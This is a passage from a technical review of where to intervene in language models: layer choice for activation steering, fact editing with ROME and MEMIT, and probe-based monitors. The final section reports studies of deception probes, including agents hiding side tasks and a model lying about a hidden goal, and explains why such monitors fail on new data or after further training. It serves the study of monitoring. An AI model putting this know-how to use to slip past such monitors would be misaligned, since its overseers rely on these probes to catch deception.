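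The growing length of the residual stream cannot explain why the gain curve rises in late layers. The curve uses the same push length at every layer, so early pushes are larger relative to the stream. Scaling each push to the length of the stream would make late pushes longer and the curve steeper. But stream length can help explain why behavioural sweeps with a fixed vector length favour earlier layers.

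Freezing the context leaves out steering that acts through other tokens, which tends to work better in earlier layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared this route with steering the last token directly in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their prompts asked which month comes a given number of months after another. They shifted either the starting month's vector towards that of a different month, or the last token's vector towards the average for prompts with a different answer. Shifting the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token worked mainly in the last third. The pattern was the same for days of the week and hours on a clock.

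The late gains in GPT-2 fit this result because they also come from pushes on the last token. A sweep that adds its vector to every token combines the two routes, so its best layer could well lie in between. The exact boundary may differ for other types of task, since all three tasks in this study involve the same kind of arithmetic.

A gain curve also covers only one pass through the model, while most steering aims to change a whole answer. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats the pass and the answer as separate dynamical systems, one running through the layers and the other through the steps of generation. A push after layer 14 of 32 changes what attention can read from that token in the 18 later layers, including when the model generates later tokens. A push after the last layer can influence later tokens only by changing which word the model writes now. For example,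 when Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the last-layer vector acted mostly by substituting tokens at the very start of the answer.

One could test gain curves against behaviour by pushing every token and replacing the concept score with the difference in log-probability between the two answers to each of Raj's questions. The layers with the highest gains in Llama 3.1 8B should then be close to layers 12–16, where Raj found steering most effective. If they were not, the most likely remaining explanation would be the size of the push, because neither Raj's score nor this one depends on generated text.

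### What the prediction costs

Nettasinghe and Joseph give no running times, but building the reduced model with finite differences takes more layer evaluations than directly measuring the gain curve it predicts. The reduced model needs two evaluations for each of 32 directions in each of 36 layers, or 2,304 per prompt. Direct measurement needs 1,332, because it makes two pushes at each layer and runs the remaining layers each time.

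Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, can produce the same curve with much less compute. One backward pass gives the derivative of the final score with respect to the state at every layer. Taking the inner product with $v_k$ at each layer then gives all the gains, with no reduction to 32 dimensions. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes, or 108 layer evaluations. The reduced model is still useful as evidence that a few numbers can describe the effect of a push, but it isn't needed to find the layer with the highest gain.

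The backward pass takes much less compute than a behavioural sweep. Hundia and colleagues' sweeps tested 110 combinations of layer and strength on 50 questions, which takes 5,500 runs. A gain curve for the same 50 questions would take about as much compute as 150 runs. The difference is larger for open-ended answers. Even an imperfect gain curve could therefore save compute overall by narrowing a sweep to a few layers.

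### Directions that later layers amplify

A Jacobian can also supply the steering vector. For a source layer and a later target layer, the top singular vector of the Jacobian between them is the direction in which a change to the source layer changes the target layer most. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026), call this method Power Steering, after power iteration, the algorithm that finds the vector. Power iteration starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $J^\top J$. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, each step makes the vector's component along the top direction 2.25 times larger relative to its component along the second, or about 58 times larger after five steps. Backpropagation can do these multiplications without storing the matrix.

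Each pair of layers takes about 15 passes through the model, so trying all pairs is practical. *Power Steering*, a blog post on the method, did this for a single prompt on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. It then measured how much each vector changed the model's next-token probabilities. Source layers from the early-middle to the late-middle of the model had the most consistently large effects, and those in the final third had less effect.

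The first version of this map used the same push length at every layer, although the typical size of the feedforward outputs varied about fiftyfold between layers. Pushes at early layers produced incoherent text, and those at late layers seemed too weak. Setting each push to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream largely fixed both problems. But a large change in next-token probabilities sometimes reflected only a change in formatting, so someone still has to read the output at the layers the map highlights.

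Power Steering is a linear version of MELBO, an earlier method that searches for the fixed-size push with the largest effect on a later layer. Ayyub and Strand compared both with difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, on seven sets of questions about risky AI behaviour. Power Steering and MELBO both steered more strongly than the difference-of-means vectors and transferred better between question sets. Power Steering came close to MELBO when scored on the first answer token, but MELBO did slightly better on generated text. The linear approximation thus seems to work, with some loss, for pushes large enough to change behaviour.

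This cannot yet find the best layer for a chosen behaviour, because the singular vectors show what the model is sensitive to, which may not be that behaviour. The post's comparison on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) used layer 7 as the source layer, based on a rule of thumb used for MELBO rather than a map of the model. The ordinary vectors used layer 22, so any difference in results could come from the vector or the layer.

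The post's most striking result concerns Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which usually answered short arithmetic problems without working through them. Adding a vector at layer 7, chosen after a search over 378 pairs of layers, made it work step by step and raised its accuracy from 6% to 90%. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 80% on another set of similar problems but fell from 79% to 68% on hard word problems.

Other work also uses Jacobians for steering. *An exploration of the J lens* treats the singular vectors of the Jacobian from a layer to the output as that layer's local steering directions. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computes a modified Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and uses it to steer other text towards the bridge.

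### Steering with fewer side effects

A high-gain push can disturb much else besides its target. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, look for the push that achieves a given change with the least disturbance to the model's predictions. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from the steering layer to the final state, and let $H$ describe how strongly changes in the final state affect the predicted probabilities. The disturbance caused by a small push $\delta$ is then about

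$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J.$$

If $\beta$ is the concept direction at the end of the model, $q = J^\top\beta$ is the direction that raises the concept score fastest. The least disruptive push for a given change in score points along $G^{-1}q$. For example, suppose $q=(1,1)$ and $G$ makes pushes along the second axis nine times as disruptive as pushes along the first. The push along $q$ that raises the score by 1 is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a disturbance of 1.25. The push $(0.9, 0.1)$, which points along $G^{-1}q$, raises the score by the same amount with a disturbance of 0.45.

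Wang and colleagues tested this on three kinds of verb-ending change, such as "run" to "runs". At early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the five standard methods disturbed unrelated words 1.8 to 3.6 times as much as the full method in the median case. The full method also did better at these layers than a version that steered along $q$, but its advantage over that version was no longer statistically significant about three quarters of the way through the models.

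The same mathematics sets a limit on what linear theory can tell us about the choice of layer. The least possible disturbance for a change of size $\rho$ is $\rho^2/(2q^\top G^{-1}q)$. If $J$ and $H$ are invertible, then

$$q^\top G^{-1}q = \beta^\top J\,(J^\top H J)^{-1}J^\top\beta = \beta^\top H^{-1}\beta,$$

which does not depend on the layer. With the ideal direction, every layer is equally good, because some push at any layer can produce any desired small change at the end. In practice, later layers shrink many directions almost to nothing, so the ideal push at an early layer may have to be very long. The linear approximation then breaks down. A preference for one layer therefore has to come from a limit on the size or direction of the push, or from nonlinear effects.

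### Feedback at every layer

Control theory offers a way to avoid choosing a single layer. A controller measures how far a system is from its target and corrects it at every step. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply this to the average difference $e_k$ between the states for desired and undesired text. With a push $u_k$, the difference at the next layer is

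$$e_{k+1} = A_k(e_k-u_k)+w_k,$$

where $A_k$ is an average Jacobian and $w_k$ collects everything that it misses.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues show that common steering methods are proportional controllers, which push by a fixed multiple of the current error. Such a controller never quite reaches its target if $w_k$ persists. For example, in one dimension with $A=0.8$ and $w=0.1$, the error settles at 0.5 without steering. A push of half the error only reduces this to 0.17. They add a second term, the sum of past errors, which keeps growing until the remaining error disappears. A third term depends on how fast the error is changing and prevents the correction from overshooting.

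In Gemma 2 2B, the full controller cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%, compared with 0.68% for the proportional version. In Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21%. The differences between the two versions are about as large as the variation between runs. In addition, the theory describes where the error settles in the long run, and a model may have too few layers to get there. If each layer keeps 95% of the error, about a quarter of it remains after 26 layers.

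These pushes do not adapt to the prompt, because the method computes them in advance from average states. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, measure the last token's state at each layer while the model runs. If $\beta_k^*$ is the desired strength of the concept at layer $k$, their push is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top x_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

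The bracketed term measures how much of the concept is still missing. The matrix $K_k$ comes from a backward calculation from the last layer through the Jacobians, which weighs the remaining error against the size of all the pushes. Much like the minimum-energy schedule, $K_k$ therefore accounts for what later layers will do to the push, but it can also change the push's direction.

Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians once, around an average path, and reuse them for every prompt. This works if a layer's Jacobian is similar across inputs. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between the Jacobians' main directions reached about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. The approximation is therefore least reliable at the depths where single-layer steering often works best.

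They also tested a controller with the same targets but no Jacobians, which allows us to see what the model of later layers adds. The table gives the share of toxic continuations:

| Model | No steering | Feedback without Jacobians | Feedback with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

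The Jacobians clearly helped in the three smaller models. In the largest, they reduced the number of toxic continuations from about 14 to 11 out of 5,000. On questions about common misconceptions, the full method raised Qwen2.5 14B's combined score for true and informative answers from 53% to 76%, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 79% to 72%.

This is the best evidence here that a linear model of depth can improve generated text. The controller intervenes at every layer, so it does not identify a best one. Skifstad and colleagues avoid a search over layers, but they tune the target strength and the penalties by trial. Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of memory. For Llama 3 8B, the matrices $K_k$ contain about 540 million numbers, but for a single fixed concept the formula needs only the vector $K_k v_k$ at each layer.

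### No steering layer from particle theory yet

None of these methods uses an interacting-particle model, and none of the particle papers discussed earlier uses its clustering times to predict the best layer for steering. The turnpike theory comes closest, since it implies that the gain should rise exponentially towards the last layers if attention undoes pushes at a steady rate during the plateau. The late-rising curves in GPT-2 look similar, but a concept direction that turns with depth would also make them rise.

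Pushing along $v_L$ at every layer, instead of along each layer's own $v_k$, would help distinguish these explanations. If the layers carried the push forward unchanged, its gain would be 1 wherever it was made. If they undid it, earlier pushes would still have lower gain, and we could compare the rate of that decline with the rate at which attention pulls tokens together.

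## Does knowing where a fact forms tell us where to edit it?

Most methods for editing a fact change the feedforward network in one layer or a few neighbouring ones. The obvious place to edit is where the model recalls the fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced causal tracing to find that place and ROME to edit it.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" three times. The first run is normal and records the model's internal states. The second adds random noise to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The third adds the same noise but puts one recorded state back, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

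$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's effect would be 0.54. Restoring a single feedforward output usually does little, so researchers restore the outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together.

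Averaged over many facts, two places have strong effects. One is the last token of the subject ("Needle") in the early to middle layers, where the feedforward networks matter most. The other is the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from there.

### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

The second matrix of a feedforward network, $W$, turns an internal vector $k$ (the key) into the network's output $Wk$. ROME takes the key at the last subject token and searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes $W$ by

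$$\Delta = \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

so that the same key now produces $v^*$. The matrix $C$ describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other outputs small.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng and Sen Sharma, 2023) used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. The first of these six layers supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.

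Early results seemed to justify this use of tracing. When *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tried ROME at different places, edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. But this comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, a fact with a strong trace at some layer should be easier to edit there than a fact with a weak one.

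### Tracing does not predict which edits succeed

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They edited each fact at nine layers and measured how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

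They repeated the comparison with MEMIT and with fine-tuning of one or five layers, and varied the task, for example by erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Across these combinations, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variance, while the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% on average. Tracing helped most clearly when the edit had to restore the correct answer from a noised subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

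The figure of 94.7% overstates how much the choice of layer matters. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of that variance must come from edits failing at layer 28. With so little variation among the other layers, no predictor could have added much. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects, so the high scores cannot fully explain the result.

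### A newer comparison across layers

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. They applied MEMIT edits to four layers at a time, at different depths, and compared the edits' success with the tracing effect at the same depth. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early to middle layers, while edits kept working over a much wider range of layers.

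The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, not facts. Tracing effects and editing success can both decline with depth on average, even if the facts with the strongest traces at a given layer are no easier to edit there. The LLaDA result therefore supports using average traces to choose a rough range of layers, but the Dream result shows that this can miss many layers that would work equally well.

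Poor tracing is unlikely to explain the Dream result. Park and Jo also located facts by deleting feedforward outputs and by using gradients, and in Dream both methods had a rank correlation of 0.98 with tracing. They still used a sweep to choose each model's edit layers. The best four layers were 1–4 in Llama 3 8B, 7–10 in Qwen2.5 7B, and 4–7 in both LLaDA and Dream.

### Why the two questions come apart

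Suppose a model answers "Paris" when one number in the residual stream is positive and "Rome" when it is negative. Layer 6 adds 3 to this number and every other layer adds nothing. In a run where noise has removed the 3, restoring layer 6's output brings back "Paris", while restoring layer 10's output does nothing. But in a run without noise, editing layer 10 to add −6 makes the total −3, so the model answers "Rome". Tracing finds the layer that supplies the fact, but an edit can work at any layer where it can outweigh that layer's contribution.

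Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. They note that this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. It is less surprising if many middle layers do similar work.

An edit should also work when someone rephrases the question, carry over to reasoning that uses the fact, and leave other facts alone. Tracing does not measure these properties. Newer studies suggest that the choice of layer affects them more than it affects success on the edited prompt itself.

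### One layer for all facts

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the best single layer. They tried every layer for every fact in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using a variant of ROME. On ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, the best layer for each fact gave accuracies of 100%, 96.9% and 100%, while the best single layer gave 99.9%, 96.7% and 97.6%. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the accuracies for Gemma 3 were 93.0% and 85.4%. Because the search covered every layer, even a perfect way of locating individual facts could not beat the separate-layer figures, and so would usually gain little on this measure.

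The best single layer varied little between datasets but sat in different parts of the three models, so relative depth is not a safe guide to it. To find it without trial edits, Datta and colleagues compute two gradients for each layer's weights, one for the old answer and one for the new. They choose the layer where the inner product of the two, summed over a sample of facts, is largest. On ZsRE, this raised accuracy on rephrased questions above the average for three random layers in all three models:

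| Model | Random layers | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% | 88.0% |

Tracing also beat random choice. The gradient method did better than tracing in most comparisons, but its combined score in GPT-2 XL was only about 2% higher on average.

Many researchers still use tracing, sometimes along with a small sweep. *Moir* (2026) chose its edit layers by tracing, and found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence was worded. *TASK Memory* (2026) instead tested layers 4, 6 and 8 of Qwen3-8B and chose layer 6. At that layer 15 of 16 rephrased prompts worked, compared with 12 of 16 at each of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

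### Rephrased and multi-step questions

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME at different layers of GPT-J. The questions combined two facts. For example, to answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the model has to identify the building first and then its country. The researchers edited one of the two facts at a time, then tested the edit with a reworded direct question and with the two-step question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

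| Layer | First fact edited: rephrased question | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: rephrased question | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Edits to the first fact work best in early layers and edits to the second work best in late layers, even though late edits do poorly on rephrased prompts. Dividing the two-step score by the rephrasing score makes this pattern clearer. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 31% to 10% for the first fact and rises from 5% to 36% for the second.

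The order in which the model works explains this. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examined two-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The intermediate answer was first readable at around layer 6 at the end of the phrase describing it, and at around layer 13 at the last token. The final answer followed at around layer 19. If a question describes the Burj Khalifa without naming it, an edit to "Burj Khalifa is in the UAE" cannot help until the model has worked out which building is meant. Knowing where a representation forms does help here, because it gives the earliest layer at which the edit can be useful.

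Putting a full copy of the edit into six layers between 5 and 20 raised the average two-step score from 16.1% to 31.6%. But on a separate test, the share of related facts that stayed intact fell from 76% to 17%, and the generated text became repetitive. Yao and colleagues instead trained the model on examples that required it to use the new fact. In Llama 3 8B, this method scored 57.3% on multi-step questions, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 11.5% for MEMIT. Choosing a better layer may therefore not be the most effective remedy.

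He and colleagues link the failures on rephrased questions to differences in the subject's key. The average cosine between the subject's keys in the original and rephrased prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so edits at late layers often don't take effect when the question is rephrased.

This pattern does not hold for every editing method. *LSTMem* (2026) fine-tuned small added matrices in one third of Qwen3.5-2B's 24 layers at a time, making 512 edits in a row before starting again from the original model:

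| Layers | Edited question | Rephrased question | Unrelated fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| 9–16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
| 17–24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

With fine-tuning, edits in the last third of the layers carried over best to rephrased prompts, but they also damaged far more unrelated facts than earlier edits did. ROME's late edits affect too few prompts, while late fine-tuning edits affect too many, possibly because ROME ties each edit to one key and fine-tuning does not.

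### Thousands of edits in a row

Side effects accumulate when someone keeps editing the same model. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 8,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. By the end, the model answered 3% of the edited ZsRE questions correctly when edited with ROME and none when edited with MEMIT. Their own method trains a network to choose a subset of layers for each edit. It scored 82.1% on edited questions, barely above the 81.0% for random subsets, but 48.4% on unrelated questions, compared with 30.3% for random subsets. This is better evidence for choosing layers separately for each fact than the single-edit studies provide, although the benefit is mainly in limiting damage to unrelated answers.

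*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025) found one cause of such damage. Repeated edits greatly increase the norms of the edited matrices, so the edited layers contribute more and more to the output, even for text unrelated to the edits.

### What a theory of depth could add

ROME's formula separates what such a theory could predict from what it could not. If another input has the key $k'$ at the edited layer, the edit changes the layer's output by

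$$\Delta k' = s\,r, \qquad r = v^*-Wk, \qquad s = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The edit therefore adds a fixed vector $r$, like a steering vector, multiplied by a number $s$ that depends on the input. $s$ is 1 for the edited prompt and should be close to 0 for unrelated text. Yao and colleagues similarly describe edits as an added term controlled by a gate. The implications for which layer to edit are inferred from this description and have not been shown by experiment.

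For a small push, the effect on the answer is $s$ times a gain, which depends on the Jacobians of the later layers. But ROME finds $v^*$ by running those layers until the new answer appears, so it can make up for a low gain with a larger push. This would explain why edits succeed at almost every layer. A theory of propagation could still predict how large the push must be, which matters because every other input receives the same push, scaled by its own $s$.

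Suppose an answer changes once its score shifts by 6, and the edit shifts it by 10 on the original prompt. If $s$ is 0.8 for a rephrased question and 0.35 for a question about a similar subject, the shifts are 8 and 3.5, so only the rephrased question gets the new answer, as intended. At a later layer where $s$ is 0.5 for the rephrased question and still 0.35 for the similar subject, the rephrased question shifts by only 5 and the edit fails. Doubling the push raises that shift to 10, which is enough, but it also raises the shift for the similar subject to 7 and changes an answer that should have stayed the same. The theory can predict how strong the push will be at the output, but a stronger push does not make the edit more selective.

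An edit's selectivity depends on the keys, which are computed by the layers before the edit. In GPT-style models, tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle was built in" have the same key at "Needle". An edit to the location therefore changes the edited layer's output at "Needle" by the same amount in both prompts, and only the later layers can make it affect one answer and not the other. A gain computed for each prompt would help here, but it cannot show whether the edit will still apply to the subject when different words come before it.

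The gradient method of Datta and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct test, and none of these editing studies uses a particle or continuous-depth model. For one token and one feedforward matrix, the inner product of the two gradients is

$$(g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}})\,\|k\|^2,$$

where each $g$ is the derivative of that answer's loss with respect to the layer's output. The $g$ terms carry information back through all the later layers, so the method's success suggests that propagation helps to identify a good edit layer. But the formula contains only the original prompt's key and does not measure how $s$ changes with wording. A fuller test would compute both the gain and $s$ at every layer, for rephrased questions and for questions about similar subjects, and check whether together they predict the results of an editing sweep.

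## Which layers should a monitor read?

A monitor doesn't change the model, so later layers can't undo its work as they can with a steering vector. The choice of layer depends on what the states there contain and in what form. The best layer can differ for detecting whether a property is present in the states, whether a simple probe can read it there, and whether the model will use it.

### Present, readable and used

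Suppose a state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 1 or −1 at random, and we want to know whether they agree. The property is present, because the two numbers determine it. But a linear probe, which scores a state by a weighted sum of its numbers, has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights, which is no better than guessing. If the next layer adds the product $ab$ as a third number, a probe that reads it is always right. If the rest of the model doesn't use this number, the property is readable but has no effect on behaviour.

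The layer that computed $ab$ added no information. Each layer calculates its output from the previous layer's states alone, so for any property $Y$ of the input,

$$I(Y;x_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y;x_\ell).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the states of all tokens after $\ell$ layers, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can put what remains into a form that a simple probe can use.

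This inequality applies to all tokens taken together. A single token's vector can still gain information from earlier tokens through attention, and many probes read only the last token. Before the first layer, the vector of a final full stop contains nothing about whether the sentence is true. So probes improve with depth partly because the model gathers information at the token they read.

Models often don't use the properties that probes can read. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three properties, including nesting depth and which bracket had to close next. Removing the nesting-depth directions had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next destroyed it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined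 a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model used changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally large features that only the probe used changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

The mismatch can also depend on depth. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that changing the object tokens in the middle layers affected the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count easily, but changing the tokens no longer affected the answer. Okamoto and Sarti found the opposite order in Llama 3.3 70B, where the partner's expertise was readable long before patching it had much effect.

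A property that a monitor can read but the model doesn't use can still be a good warning sign. But further training could erase it without visibly changing the model's behaviour, and the monitor would then stop working.

### Best layers in probe sweeps

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes at every layer of several models to detect made-up answers. The best layers lay between 40% and 90% of depth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained probes to judge whether a statement in the prompt was true. Both studies included the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B:

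| Dataset | Study | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Guo and colleagues | 13 |
| TruthfulQA | *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* | 14 |
| HaluEval-QA | *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* | 15 |
| FEVER | *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* | 17 |
| TrueFalse | Guo and colleagues | 21 |
| HaluEval2 | Guo and colleagues | 28 |

The best relative depth therefore ranges from 0.41 to 0.88 for closely related properties in one model. Some of this spread comes from differences in method, since Guo and colleagues read single attention heads rather than the residual stream. Much of it may be noise among layers that perform about equally well. In Qwen2.5 7B, Guo and colleagues selected the best layer for HELM on five overlapping training sets and got five different layers.

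*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes at half depth, three-quarters depth and the final layer in nine models. Only one of twelve comparisons with the final layer showed a clear difference, with AUROC 0.024 higher at half depth. Twelve independent tests at the 95% level would produce at least one such result by chance almost half the time. The range of layers that work about equally well can be just as wide for other properties. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) detected with about 80% accuracy whether a 42-layer model had bypassed its written reasoning, at any layer from 10 to 25.

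A probe's fit to its training examples is even weaker evidence about the layer. *RAPTOR* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. With 4,096 numbers per token, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, including a random one.

### Transfer to new data

Layers that look equally good on familiar data can behave very differently on new data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. A probe that only checks whether the city and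 country belong together would make this error, because it would give the true sentence "Paris is not in Australia" a low score. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence.

The truth of arithmetic statements became readable in much later layers than the truth of simple facts, presumably because the model first has to work out the result. The same held for statements that required counting several cities. So a monitor for mistakes in reasoning may need to read a later layer than one for factual errors, even if both are supposed to detect "truth".

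Moving to another layer doesn't solve every transfer problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters failed in new domains because the models represented deception along a different direction there, not because the layers were mismatched. Adding training examples in other styles restored almost perfect detection in the 4B and 27B models. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the layer.

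The type of lie matters too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in Llama 3.3 70B trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies the user had asked for. A probe can also learn something other than its label. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) chose the layer where a probe was most accurate at telling three kinds of reasoning apart, and concluded that the probe was detecting the format of the questions. A sweep that scores layers only on data like the training set would reward this kind of shortcut.

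### Reading several layers at once

A monitor can read many layers instead of choosing one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and averaged the scores. Averaging improved AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, raising the mean from 0.875 with the best single layer to 0.897. Fitting a separate weight for each layer did no better, with a mean of 0.896.

A simple calculation shows why the gain is modest. Suppose $m$ layers give equally good scores, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $r$. Averaging multiplies the variance of the error by

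$$r + \frac{1-r}{m}.$$

With $r=0.8$, reading 32 layers improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 11%, the same as the average improvement Guo and colleagues measured. Six layers would give 9.5%, so a few well-spaced layers should capture most of the benefit.

The comparison may exaggerate the gain from averaging, because the single-layer probe read one attention head while the average used a head from every layer. Some of the improvement could come from reading more heads. Averaging probes on the residual stream did better still on HELM, the dataset where averaging had helped most, but that test did not compare the average with a probe on one residual-stream layer.

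Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used six layers evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of depth. They trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that a model should know to be false. They then asked AI agents if they had done anything the user hadn't requested, and read the agents' internal states during the answers. The best probe detected hidden side tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

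In a second test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A small transformer that read the states at many tokens and six layers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although the text gave no clue. It is hard to tell how much reading six layers helped, because this probe also read many tokens and had far more capacity than a linear one.

Even very accurate probes may not be safe to rely on alone. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, but judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

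### The Jacobian lens

Probes need labelled examples of whatever they are supposed to detect. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed at the AI company Anthropic, needs none. It shows which words a state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they compute an average Jacobian from that layer to the last:

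$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token $t$ in them, and the effect on that token and all later ones. To read a state, they apply

$$\text{lens}(x_{\ell,t}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,x_{\ell,t})\big).$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The lens replaces all later layers with one fixed matrix. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens, an older method that reads every layer as if it were the last.

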